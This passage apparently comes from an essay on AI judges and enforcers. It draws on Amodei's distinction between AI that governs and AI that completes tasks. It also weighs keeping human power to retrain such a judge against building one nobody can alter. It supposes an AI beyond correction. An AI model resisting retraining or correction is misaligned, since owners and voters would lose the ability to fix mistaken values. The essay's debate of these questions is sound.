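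Amodei distinguishes between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug. AI judges would blur this distinction, because an AI that decides one shareholder's lawsuit has completed a task, but AIs that decide every lawsuit about property are governing the economy unless people can overrule them.

Human authority also conflicts with the first requirement for an AI enforcer, a *V* too high for any controller to overcome. If people can retrain an AI judge when it makes mistakes, a controller who dominates those people can have it retrained too. Developers could prevent this by building a judge that nobody can alter, but if they got its values slightly wrong, neither the owners nor the voters could correct them.
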